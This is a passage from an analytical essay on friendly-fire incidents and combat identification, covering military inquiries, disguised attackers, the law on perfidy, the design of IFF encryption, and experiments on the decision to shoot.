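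GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony from the US Congress's audit office, covers the aftermath. A court martial acquitted the one officer it tried, and ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling. According to GAO, the accident board blamed "a chain of events" that began, before either pilot took off, with the task force's failure to give its component forces clear guidance.

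### The Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed by about 100 feet. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025.

The Gettysburg directed the carrier group's air defence, yet it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had been attacking ships, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would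 return.

Equipment failures then took away much of what the crew might have used instead. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network that ships and jets use to share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than expected, so commanders sent some of the strike jets to hunt drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. As the jets came back, a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar problems.

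The cruiser's IFF had failed in several ways during the voyage. A new shift took over in the combat information centre just as the jets were returning, and nobody had told these operators that the IFF was not working. They believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Here the IFF fault was on the shooter's side, while over Kuwait it was on the target's, but both crews saw a contact that gave no friendly answer. The operators here also believed that all friendly aircraft had returned, so they wrongly put the base rate of friendly contacts at zero and had little reason to look for contrary evidence. According to The Washington Times (2025), the investigators thought "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly.

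The error also continued after people had started to notice it. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff saw friendly symbols where the display had shown a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the responsible watch officer gave any order to break off or hold fire. By then the Gettysburg had targeted a third jet, although it did not fire.

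The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". That is much harsher than the verdict on the Patriot crew, who had complied with their rules, or on the captain of the Vincennes, whom the Pentagon cleared. The three inquiries did not apply the same test. The RAF Board asked whether the crew had followed their rules, while the Navy's investigators in 2025 measured the captain's decision against all the information available to him, a test that a crew could fail even if they followed their rules.

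A summary of an inquiry can change the lesson readers take from it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough. It does not list faulty equipment as a cause. But the investigators' description of the captain's circumstances, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, begins with the deficient IFF and data links, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the type of weapon system the ship carries. Someone who read only the press release might improve training without fixing the IFF.

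### Nights when nothing happened

A senior Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem on the Gettysburg was "across the board", not confined to cruisers, and that more than 30 American surface ships had taken part in the sustained fighting. Presumably some of those ships had the same fault and were under similar strain but did not shoot down a friendly aircraft. The fault clearly contributed to the loss of the jet, but the Gettysburg inquiry can't show how much it raises the risk on an average night.

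The same goes for the Tornado. The Board knew about one flight with a failed IFF because it ended in a shootdown. If 100 coalition aircraft had flown home with failed IFFs during the invasion and Patriots had shot down one, the risk per flight would have been 1 per cent. If only five had done so, the risk would have been 20 per cent, and fixing the warning light would have been far more urgent.

Investigators who look hard for contributory factors will find some. Missing equipment, tired watch crews and badly circulated plans are probably common in war. To learn which of these factors matter most, investigators would need to look for them with equal care in missions where no one was lost, and armies seldom fund that work. Near misses would be the best place to start. If the Patriot crew had hesitated for a few more seconds, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, and there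 would have been no Board of Inquiry.

The third jet near the Gettysburg is a partial exception, since an inquiry covered it only because the cruiser had fired at two others. Why the crew did not shoot at it may be as useful to know as why they shot at the others. The frigate Sides offers a similar comparison for the Vincennes. Such comparisons come closest to showing which condition made the difference, but the ships in a single pair differ in too many ways to settle the question.

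### Open cases from the 2026 war with Iran

First accounts of a shootdown deserve much less trust than completed inquiries. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared what Admiral Crowe announced after the Vincennes shootdown with what Fogarty's inquiry found.

| | First official account | Fogarty's inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | More than 500 mph | Between 400 and 475 mph |
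| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Flight path | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Each of these errors made the airliner look more like an attacker. They were not necessarily deliberate, because the first information usually comes from the people who fired and includes the mistakes that led them to fire.

The United States and Israel began military operations against Iran on 28 February 2026. On the morning of 2 March in Kuwait, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, reported these facts in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said that the cause was under investigation. Kuwait has acknowledged the incident. The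 Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire without giving a cause.

Everything beyond that is preliminary. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, a March TWZ article (Newdick, 2026), relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The report relied on three unnamed people familiar with early accounts. An unconfirmed video seems to show the fighter close enough for its pilot to see the target. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that an accidental launch might explain one loss but not three. The Kuwaiti pilot may have mistaken the F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s, though Newdick thought it highly improbable that anyone would make that mistake three times at close range.

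If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the three losses may have come from one identification error. Once he had decided the formation was Iranian, he would have had no reason to reconsider for the second and third aircraft. That would fit the Gettysburg case, in which the crew fired at a second jet within about a minute of the first and then targeted a third. But this is conjecture until the investigators publish their findings.

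The loss of the F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 is even less clear. CENTCOM preliminarily assessed that the pilot, who survived, ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, after several Iranian drone and missile threats against ships and American forces in the area. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that a full investigation is under way. Iran's armed forces also attributed the loss to a mistake by an American aircraft, specifically another F-16, but a semi-official Iranian news agency contradicted them. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it is not certain a weapon struck the jet.

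Nobody has reported that an Iranian aircraft imitated a friendly one in either case, but too little is established to conclude that none did. Answers may take a while. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee records that the Tornado inquiry took 12 months. Another British inquiry, into friendly fire on a Royal Marine landing craft in March 2003, finished that December, but its report did not appear until February 2006.

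### When the defenders held their fire

Inquiries into misses provide a useful balance, because the same caution that would have saved the Tornado can get the people who exercise it killed. On 17 May 1987, fourteen months before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and the frigate never fired back.

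The Stark's crew knew that the aircraft was Iraqi but misjudged its intention. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and its aircraft regularly flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, so an approaching Iraqi fighter was a familiar sight. Even a perfect device for recognising aircraft would have given the crew no new information. Iraq said that its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian vessel. If that was true, the encounter involved both a miss by the Americans and a false alarm by the Iraqi pilot, though neither side was imitating anyone.

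American captains in the Gulf knew what had happened to the Stark, which plausibly made them readier to shoot. The Vincennes was in the same waters, facing another aircraft that did not answer its radio calls. Two incidents can't establish that one led to the other, but each captain would probably have done better with the other's criterion for firing.

On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, an American F/A-18 pilot believed he had found an Iraqi MiG-25, but he held fire because he did not get the confirmation he needed from an AWACS, and the aircraft escaped. Some American aviators have argued that these strict rules led to the loss of another Navy F/A-18, which a MiG-25 probably shot down that night. Their argument, which is disputed, assumes that the two MiG-25s were the same aircraft and that a shot would have hit. It also leaves out the benefit of the rules. The sky was full of coalition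 aircraft, and looser rules would have put friendly pilots at risk, though nobody can name those who would have been killed.

A more recent attack may not have involved an identification error. On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Officials at first suggested that the defenders had confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time. Officials later said it had probably flown too low for the defenders to detect. Both were early assessments. If the first is right, the defenders needed a better way to recognise returning drones, whereas if they never saw the drone, they needed better sensors, and no rule about when to fire would have helped. Even if the defenders did confuse the two drones, that would not show that the militia was imitating a friendly one, because the two could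 have arrived together by chance.

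## Enemies who posed as friends, and the devices built to expose them

The drone that hit Tower 22 may have arrived alongside a friendly one by chance, but other attackers have imitated friends or civilians on purpose. Their attacks killed people, and soldiers who had learned to distrust a friendly sign then attacked people who were showing it honestly. Engineers have found good ways to stop an enemy from copying a coded radio reply, but no such protection exists for a white flag or an ordinary car.

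### Shellfire that passed for American

German tanks at Osheim in January 1945 made their fire look like American shells falling short. The Americans halted their planned twelve-minute barrage and so lost about a third of its value, according to Shrader, who took the case from an Army observer's report of April 1945.

Firing again at longer range was a good way for the gunners to check for an honest error, because American shells would then have landed farther from the battalion. When the battalion reported the same thing, the most likely explanation was that the shells were not American. The gunners stopped firing anyway, and it took an investigation to find the tanks.

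The division's later rule against halting planned barrages made the trick useless, but it also kept battalions from stopping real friendly fire. Shrader describes many American barrages in Europe that fell short, so the division may have been ignoring warnings that were usually true.

In another incident, a patrol from the 11th Armored Division came under small-arms fire and radioed for artillery. The Germans were listening, and when the American gunners announced that their shells were on the way, German guns fired on the patrol. The patrol thought the shells were American and called off the barrage.

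Japanese gunners on Guam and elsewhere in the Pacific also waited for American artillery to fire before firing. The Office of Technology Assessment thought they might have had a different reason, since the noise made their guns harder to locate by sound. American troops still took the incoming shells for friendly fire, though the gunners may not have intended this.

### Borrowed uniforms

In December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes, the SS officer Otto Skorzeny sent a few dozen English-speaking soldiers through the American lines in American uniforms and jeeps. They were part of Operation Greif, a plan to seize bridges over the Meuse and spread confusion. The Germans never took the bridges. The infiltrators cut telephone wires and switched road signs, among other sabotage, but did little damage.

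The Americans' reaction was far more disruptive. A rumour spread that the infiltrators meant to kill or capture General Eisenhower, and his staff kept him under heavy guard. Sentries began to question everyone about things an American ought to know. Omar Bradley, who commanded an army group, recalled in his memoirs that one sentry asked him for the capital of Illinois. Bradley correctly answered Springfield, but the sentry thought it was Chicago. Another general, Bruce Clarke, was held under arrest for some time after he put the Chicago Cubs in the wrong baseball league. Nervous guards also killed at least two American soldiers.

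Many genuine Americans will fail such a test, and a well-prepared spy may pass it. The sentry also has to know the right answer. Because there were so few infiltrators, nearly everyone who answered wrongly must have been a real American, and mistaking them for infiltrators probably did more harm than the sabotage.

Most of the known damage from the Karbala raid came from the attack itself. On 20 January 2007, about a dozen men in American-style uniforms drove up to a government compound in the Iraqi city of Karbala, in large black vehicles like those American officials used. Iraqi guards let them through. The attackers killed one American soldier at the compound and abducted four others, whom they shot soon afterwards. The guards' decision is understandable because genuine American convoys were common and false ones almost unheard of, so a guard who stopped such vehicles would expect to annoy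 an ally.

In Afghanistan, most of the attackers in Afghan uniform were real soldiers or police, so checking identity papers would have stopped few of them. Some turned their weapons on the coalition troops who were training them. Published counts differ slightly, but there were roughly 15 to 20 such attacks in 2011, more than 40 in 2012 and about 15 in 2013. The 2012 attacks killed about 60 coalition troops. Commanders blamed Taliban infiltration for only a minority of the attacks, and many of the others seem to have begun as personal quarrels.

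Afghan forces had roughly 340,000 members in 2012, and there was about one attack for every 7,500 of them. An interview that identified 90 per cent of future attackers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would have flagged about 3,400 loyal men to catch about 40 attackers. Commanders relied heavily on measures that did not require them to know who would attack. They posted armed guards at meetings with Afghans, and in September 2012 they restricted joint operations by smaller units. Attacks fell by about two-thirds the next year, but coalition troops were also withdrawing and handing over the fighting, so the new measures may explain only part of the drop. The measures also hindered training, which was the reason for working with Afghan forces.

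### Drivers at Iraqi checkpoints

Suicide bombers in Iraq drove ordinary cars, so American soldiers at checkpoints and in convoys had to judge whether each approaching driver was one. Their procedure, called escalation of force, went from signals and shouts to warning shots, and then to shots at the car or its driver. The warnings work as a check because an innocent driver is more likely to stop, but a driver may not notice or understand them. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-ranking American commander in Iraq, complained to Stars and Stripes (2006), an American military newspaper, that most of the young soldiers shouting at drivers spoke no Arabic.

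Military figures reported by Stars and Stripes and by Macdonald (2006), a Reuters journalist, make it possible to compare three periods.

| Period | Incidents per week | Civilian deaths per week | Deaths per 100 incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | about 77 | about 7 | about 9 |
| Eight weeks in early 2006 | about 75 | about 4 | about 5 |
| June 2006 | about 50 | about 1 | about 2 |

These figures are rough. Commanders began tracking incidents only in July 2005, and Macdonald could not confirm an intelligence source's total of about 4,000 incidents for that year. The June number comes from a single, unusually quiet week. Many incidents also ended without a shot. Still, deaths fell much faster than incidents, which suggests that soldiers stayed nearly as suspicious but found safer ways to check for threats.

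Commanders had been trying to do this. They tested lasers for catching drivers' attention from a distance, and one brigade commander asked for cones, signs and spike mats to stop cars well before they came close. In terms of Chow's rule, such equipment lowers the penalty for checking. The improvement may not have lasted. Over roughly the next year, soldiers killed or wounded 429 civilians at checkpoints, about 36 a month, and the monthly number was rising.

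The same intelligence source told Macdonald that less than 2 per cent of the 2005 incidents involved a real threat. That would mean fewer than 80 real threats in a year when American troops killed some 350 civilians in such incidents. Most cars presumably passed without incident, so the share of all drivers who were bombers must have been far lower than 2 per cent.

A gunner might still have thought a false alarm worth risking. In March 2006, soldiers near Fallujah fired on a vehicle that turned out to be full of explosives, and Chiarelli believed many of them would have died if they had hesitated. But he also believed shooting civilians helped the insurgents recruit. Majeed Farraji, an Iraqi police general whom an American convoy had shot, said he now hated the Americans. If Chiarelli was right, each false alarm increased the number of hostile drivers in the future. The cost-weighted rule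 leaves this out because it treats the base rate as fixed.

Bombings also led some commanders to tell soldiers to fire on weaker evidence. According to an Army file summarised in the ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, car bombs had killed two soldiers around Kalsu, south of Baghdad, by October 2005. Under new procedures, troops were then to err on the side of their own safety.

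Disguised bombers were not the only cause of the shootings in the table. In March 2005, American soldiers at a roadblock in Baghdad killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was escorting a freed hostage. Human Rights Watch (2005) reported that the American inquiry found that the unit's written procedures did not cover that kind of roadblock, and found no evidence that the soldiers had trained for it before they arrived. Better training might have saved Calipari even if bombers had kept posing as civilians.

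Chiarelli wanted gunners to count the people in a car, since few suicide bombers had carried a passenger. Bombers could defeat this test by carrying passengers. In March 2007 another American general, Michael Barbero, reported that soldiers had let a car through a Baghdad checkpoint because two children were in the back seat. He said the adults then got out and blew up the car with the children inside.

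### The hostages in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, three Israeli hostages who had escaped from Hamas. The men were shirtless, and one was waving a white flag. Troops had found signs of hostages earlier that week and suspected a trap each time, according to the Israeli army's own investigation, *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (IDF, 2023).

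| Date | What troops saw or heard | What they took it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 December | A note reading "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, beside a Hamas member's identity card | A lure into an ambush |
| 10 December | Cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew from a building during a gunfight | A lure into a building that might contain explosives |
| 14 December | Signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building near barrels of a kind often found at rigged sites | A trap |
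| 15 December | Three shirtless men, one with a white flag | A threat |

The soldiers had some reason to be suspicious. The army said Hamas had tried to draw them into rigged buildings before. *Initial IDF probe* (Fabian, 2023) reported that several apparently unarmed civilians in Shejaiya had turned out to be suicide bombers. The army had not identified any Palestinian civilians there in recent days and had not considered that hostages might be walking around. A soldier who thinks everyone in civilian clothes is hostile will expect a white flag to be a trick. The Gettysburg's operators made a similar error about the base rate when they assumed no friendly jets were still in the air.

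After the gunfight on 10 December, the troops withdrew and directed tank and helicopter fire at the building. The hostages were inside but survived, and they probably escaped after the strikes killed their captors.

On 15 December the first soldier to fire had a limited view of the three men. He killed Talalka and Shamriz, while Haim fled into a building. About 15 minutes later the battalion commander heard shouts in Hebrew, sensibly ordered his troops to hold their fire and called to Haim to come out. Haim did so, but two soldiers had not heard the order over the noise of a tank, and they shot him.

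Some of the signs were harder to fake than others. A shirtless man can't hide an explosive vest, so the bare chests were good evidence that these men were not suicide bombers. The men could still have been bait. The army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that unarmed men in civilian clothes had tried to lure soldiers towards bombs in the streets (Fabian, 2023, *Battalion chief told hostage to approach*). But such a lure would have endangered the soldiers only if they followed it. The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concluded that the men were not moving threateningly and that the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing.

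The note, the cries and the signs were stronger evidence together than any of them alone, although Hamas could have staged more than one. Ynet reported that the two brigades involved had failed to share critical information. The army had special forces standing by in every combat zone to deal with buildings that might hold hostages, so troops who were unsure could have referred the case to them.

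After the shooting, the army told its troops to look for signs such as Hebrew speech, raised hands and clothing. These signs are a good reason to stop and check, but Hamas could copy any of them, so a soldier who treated them as proof would be vulnerable to the ruses the army feared.

The army's findings may not be final. VINnews' *Investigation Reveals Tragic Mistakes Leading To Hostage Yotam Haim’s Death* (2025) relays an Israeli radio report that the families have received new testimony, including from an officer who was present, and that the testimony gives a troubling picture of how the incident was handled.

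### Ruses nobody noticed, and one that never happened

During the gunfight on 10 December, a camera on an army dog recorded the hostages' cries, but troops recovered it only after the hostages were dead. Without the camera, the soldiers might have gone on believing the cries were another Hamas trick. When soldiers mistake a genuine appeal for a ruse, they become more suspicious of the next one, and the appeal can also be recorded as another example of enemy deception.

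Successful deceptions can also disappear from the record. If nobody had investigated the shelling at Osheim, historians would probably have blamed American gunners for it. Shrader warned that some other incidents recorded as friendly fire may have been German fire. An infiltrator who looks around and leaves unnoticed may not appear in the defenders' records.

The number of attempts is usually unknown too. Even if five disguised raids are known to have succeeded, sentries may have stopped none or 50 others, and some attackers may have turned back when they saw a checkpoint. Sometimes the army never established whether the person who died had been hostile. In one Iraqi case summarised by the ACLU, a man's car left the road after an encounter with an American convoy. By the time soldiers reached the car, about 60 local people had gathered and the body was gone. The investigating officer found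 that the soldiers had followed the rules of engagement, but the file contains no statements from Iraqi witnesses.

Famous cases can show how a disguise worked, but not how often it succeeded or what share of the people at a checkpoint were imitators.

### Why the law bans a false surrender but permits a false barrage

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Article 37 defines perfidy as inviting an enemy to believe that the law of war protects someone, intending to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. The article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, which mislead an enemy without exploiting his respect for the law.

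By this test, the shelling at Osheim was a ruse, because the Americans were wrong about whose shells were landing but were not relying on any legal protection. A suicide bomber who poses as a civilian to get close to soldiers commits perfidy. A separate article forbids wearing enemy uniforms during an attack or to help a military operation. The law in 1944 was less clear, and an American military court acquitted Skorzeny in 1947 of improperly using American uniforms.

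The U.S. Army Criminal Investigation Command's *CID Report of Investigation* (2005) describes a false surrender in Iraq. After a ceasefire, an Iraqi soldier came out of a building with his rifle pointed upwards and a white flag on the end of it. He then lowered the rifle and fired at the American soldiers, who shot back and killed him. The next Iraqi to come out behind a white flag might really be surrendering, but soldiers who had seen or heard of this incident would be more willing to shoot him.

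Suppose that soldiers accept surrenders as long as no more than one white flag in ten is false. If 90 men surrender sincerely and ten pretend to, the soldiers spare all 90. With one more false flag, the soldiers stop accepting surrenders, and every sincere man is in danger. The deceiver gains immediately, while the harm falls later on others, many from his own side. If each fighter could decide for himself, there would therefore be too many false surrenders. A general ban on false surrender benefits both armies, because either may need to surrender one day, but it can't protect anyone from a fighter who ignores it.

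The ban does not cover the recognition signals soldiers use among themselves. Lawyers generally regard using an enemy's password or military code as a permitted ruse, so armies have to protect those signals by technical means.

### A question only a friend can answer

Early recognition signals were easy for an enemy to see or copy. In the Battle of Cape Esperance, the American admiral ordered his ships to flash coloured recognition lights to stop them shooting at each other. The Japanese commander had hesitated to return fire because he thought another Japanese force was attacking him by mistake. He realised from the lights that the ships were American. In 1939 the US Navy tried rotating metal rods on a destroyer, which made its radar echo rise and fall in a recognisable pattern. But the Office of Technology Assessment observed that an enemy could easily have copied the rods.

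IFF's question and answer are harder to copy, but without encryption an enemy could send a valid question to make friendly aircraft reveal where they were, or give a valid answer to pass as a friend.

Encryption restricts both the question and the answer to those who hold a secret key. In Mode 4, the encrypted mode the Tornado's crew needed over Kuwait, the question starts with four radio pulses that set the timing, followed by up to 32 that carry the encrypted part. The transponder ignores any question that fails its check and answers a valid one with three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays. If the key determines the correct delay each time, an enemy who guesses has one chance in 16 of passing one question and about one in a million of passing five in a row.

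An enemy may not have to break the encryption if he can record a valid question and transmit it again later. To prevent this, the codes must change before he can reuse them. In the late 1960s the US Navy flight-tested a system that changed them automatically. In the Mark XV, a planned replacement for the existing American equipment, every set would have calculated the same sequence of codes from the same "seed" key. The codes would perhaps have changed once a second, so thousands of clocks around the world would have had to agree.

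Even this would not necessarily stop an enemy from relaying a fresh question to a real friend and passing back the answer, although accurate timing might reveal the delay. The Defense Department cancelled the Mark XV in 1990 because of its complexity and cost. The department had expected to need at least 17,000 sets and could not have afforded one for every vehicle. American forces later adopted Mode 5, which has stronger encryption and time-dependent codes.

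Keys have to reach every friendly unit before the old ones expire, without falling into enemy hands. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that crews still used printed keys and entered the values mechanically. Some Army air defence units in Europe said the rules for handling keys were so onerous that they could not train properly with IFF. Engineers were working on a way to transmit partial keys electronically. A local computer would turn each partial key into a working one, so an enemy who intercepted the transmission would learn nothing useful and no soldier would need to see the finished key.

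Allies make distribution even harder. In the Gulf War the United States fought alongside Syria, which might have been an opponent in the next war. A temporary ally needs both the keys and compatible equipment to take part in the system. The United States can change the keys when the alliance ends, but the former ally will still know how the equipment works.

A secure system also fails if its users switch it off. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had turned off their IFF sets over enemy territory in the Vietnam War because they feared a reply would give away their position.

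A valid answer is evidence that someone holds the right key, but it is not evidence of what he intends to do. An Afghan soldier planning to shoot his trainers could have given any password correctly. Verified access to AI models has the same weakness when a verified user turns hostile.

### What silence means

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes a simulated rifle-mounted device for infantry that had the same limit as aircraft IFF. A blue light came on when the soldier aimed at a friend, but the absence of a light meant only "not-a-friend".

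Silence is stronger evidence of an enemy when a larger share of the aircraft in the area are hostile. Suppose there are 1,000 aircraft, 2 per cent of the friendly ones have a broken IFF set, and no enemy can answer correctly. If half the aircraft are hostile, 500 enemies and ten friends will be silent, so silence is strong evidence of an enemy. If only five are hostile, five enemies and about 20 friends will be silent, so four out of five silent aircraft will be friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment expected future American wars to resemble the second situation, because American forces would dominate the air and most unidentified aircraft would be their own.

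Better encryption makes a valid answer more trustworthy, but it can also increase the number of friendly aircraft that fail to give one, because a pilot with an expired key or an inaccurate clock can't answer correctly. Frequent code changes therefore reduce the number of enemies accepted as friends, but may increase the number of friends mistaken for enemies if crews treat silence as hostile.

### Recognising an enemy by appearance

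IFF cannot distinguish enemies from other unknown aircraft, so defenders need other evidence. One technique uses radar echoes from the spinning blades inside a jet engine, which slightly change the echo's frequency in a pattern that depends on the type of engine. The pattern identifies the engine but not necessarily the aircraft, since the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport can use the same one. A higher-resolution radar could distinguish parts of an aircraft's body, but the Su-27, a Soviet fighter, looks like an American F-14 from the front and like an F-16 from some other angles.

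An enemy could alter such features once he knew which ones mattered, so the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States would have to keep its recognition methods secret from some allies. Most of the experts it interviewed thought no single passive sensor would be enough, but that combining several might work. An enemy would then have to alter several features at once.

Leaks do more lasting damage to this kind of recognition than to IFF. An army can replace a leaked IFF key, which makes the stolen one useless. But if the list of features leaks, its engineers have to find others that distinguish enemy aircraft from friendly ones, and there may not be many left.

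Behaviour can also serve as a recognition signal. Air defence planners leave corridors between missile zones so that friendly aircraft can pass safely. An enemy who tracks the traffic can find a corridor and fly down it, so planners have to keep moving the corridors. A friendly pilot who misses the latest change may then fly into a zone where missile crews treat every aircraft as hostile.

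## Experiments on the decision to shoot

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how many enemies wear a friendly uniform and knows how many targets of each kind people shot. Wartime records seldom contain either number. The experiments suggest that copying one friendly feature helps an enemy a little, and that a device that recognises friends prevents much friendly fire while it works. When such a device failed in a live-fire test, soldiers shot the friends it had missed about as often as they shot friends when they had no device. In a simulation, a map only ten seconds out of date led people to shoot many more friends, even after a warning.

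### Enemies in friendly uniform

For their 2009 report, Bryant and Smith placed 30 people at a fixed post in a simulated town, built from the computer game Unreal Tournament. The participants were employees of the Canadian defence research agency, students working there, and people from local universities. Soldiers walked into view one at a time, and participants aimed a rifle with the mouse and tried to shoot enemies and spare friends. Any shot that passed within about a metre of a figure counted as a decision to shoot it.

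Four features distinguished the two sides. Friends wore green Canadian camouflage, carried a C7 rifle and walked away from the post. Enemies wore olive, carried an AK-47 and walked towards it. One side also paused on the way, but which side differs between Bryant and Smith's text and their schedule of trials.

Each participant completed ten blocks of 20 figures, half of them enemies. In the first and last blocks, every figure had all the features of its own side. In each of the eight blocks between, two figures from one side had a single feature of the opposing side. For example, two enemies might wear the friendly uniform but still carry AK-47s and walk towards the post.

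Participants shot more than 80 per cent of the enemies in every block, and between 15 and 25 per cent of the friends. Even in the unaltered blocks, where every friend differed from every enemy in four ways, they shot at least one friend in seven. Since the differences were clear, those errors probably came from haste or inattention.

Bryant and Smith's significance tests imply roughly the following changes from the first block. The last column is c, the usual measure of the criterion.

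| What changed | Hit rate (percentage points) | False alarms | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two friends in enemy uniform | +1 | higher | −0.23 |
| Two friends with the enemy rifle | +3 | not higher | −0.21 |
| Two enemies in friendly uniform | −5 | not higher | +0.31 |
| Two enemies with the friendly rifle | −4 | higher | +0.20 |
| Two friends walking towards the post | +8 | higher | −0.36 |
| Two friends who paused, or didn't, like enemies | −4 | not higher | +0.24 |
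| Two enemies walking away | +3 | not higher | +0.13 |
| Two enemies who paused, or didn't, like friends | +4 | higher | −0.29 |
| Nothing (last block) | +5 | not higher | −0.14 |

The friendly uniform seems to have helped the enemies who wore it. If the whole five-point drop came from those two figures, each was about 27 percentage points more likely to survive than an ordinary enemy in the first block, and about 50 points more likely than one in the last block. Only the comparison with the last block was statistically significant, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

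Enemies who copied friendly behaviour gained no measurable advantage, perhaps because people pay more attention to clothes than to movement. But every participant saw the blocks in the same order, with the changes in behaviour after the changes in uniform and rifle, so the extra practice may have cancelled out any benefit to the enemy.

The disguises were also very incomplete. An enemy in the wrong uniform still had three features that correctly identified him, and enemies couldn't adapt after earlier ones were shot, for example by changing their rifles too. The raiders at Karbala, by contrast, copied both the clothes and the vehicles of the people they were imitating. The experiment therefore shows how people handle one misleading sign among several reliable ones, which is easier than seeing through a good disguise.

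### Which way the criterion moved

Bryant and Smith concluded that participants became slightly more willing to shoot when some enemies looked friendly, and much less willing when some friends looked like enemies, but the study's hit and false-alarm rates suggest the reverse.

The formula they print for the criterion is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations above or below 50 per cent. Someone who shoots at nearly everything has high rates of both hits and false alarms, so c is negative. A reluctant shooter has a positive c. But Bryant and Smith interpret positive values as readiness to shoot and negative values as reluctance.

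The clearest example is the block in which two friends walked towards the post. Participants shot more enemies than in the first block and somewhat more friends, so they were shooting more freely, but Bryant and Smith list this block among those where people tended to hold fire. When two enemies wore the friendly uniform, participants shot fewer enemies and no more friends. That is consistent with reluctance to shoot, but Bryant and Smith interpret it as greater readiness to shoot.

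The shift was small, whatever its direction. Bryant and Smith's abstract describes the change in the blocks with altered friends as more dramatic, but c did not differ significantly between the first block and any other block.

Participants may not have changed their rule. c depends on where the cut-off score lies relative to the midpoint between the two groups, and imitation moves that midpoint. In the earlier example, imitators reduced sensitivity from 2 to 0.5. A decider who doesn't notice the imitation keeps the same cut-off score, but c rises from about 0 to 0.75 because the hostile group has moved closer to the benign one, so he appears more cautious than before even though his rule is the same. To find out whether disguised enemies changed how people judged everyone else, an experimenter would need to compare responses to the unaltered figures separately, but Bryant and Smith report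 only the totals for each block.

Their conclusion that sensitivity held steady is also weaker than it looks. They give identical test results for sensitivity and false alarms, even though sensitivity varies on a much larger scale, so one of the two is probably a copying error. A real drop would have been hard to detect anyway. A five-point drop in hit rate lowers d′ by only about 0.25, and judging by the spread of scores in Bryant and Smith's later experiments, a difference of less than about 0.8 would not have been significant.

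### A light on the rifle and a map in the hand

In their 2011 report, Bryant and Smith used the same kind of simulation to test devices that identify friends. Twenty-four people did the task three times, in varying order: once unaided, once with the rifle-mounted light described earlier, and once with a handheld map that showed every friendly soldier as a blue dot (known in the military as blue-force tracking).

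Judging from the reported tests, the devices raised the hit rate by about 10 percentage points and lowered the false alarm rate by about 8, so sensitivity improved. There was no significant difference between the two devices.

The conditions were ideal for the devices. Every friend carried a working transponder and there were no civilians, so an unlit light always meant an enemy. At a real checkpoint, the light would also stay unlit for every ordinary driver.

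Another 24 people then used a less reliable version of the map, although Bryant and Smith discarded one person's results for poor performance. The map was up to date in the first and last blocks, but in the two middle blocks it showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier. A soldier walking at a normal pace covers about 15 metres in that time, so a participant who checked the map might see a man standing where there was no blue dot.

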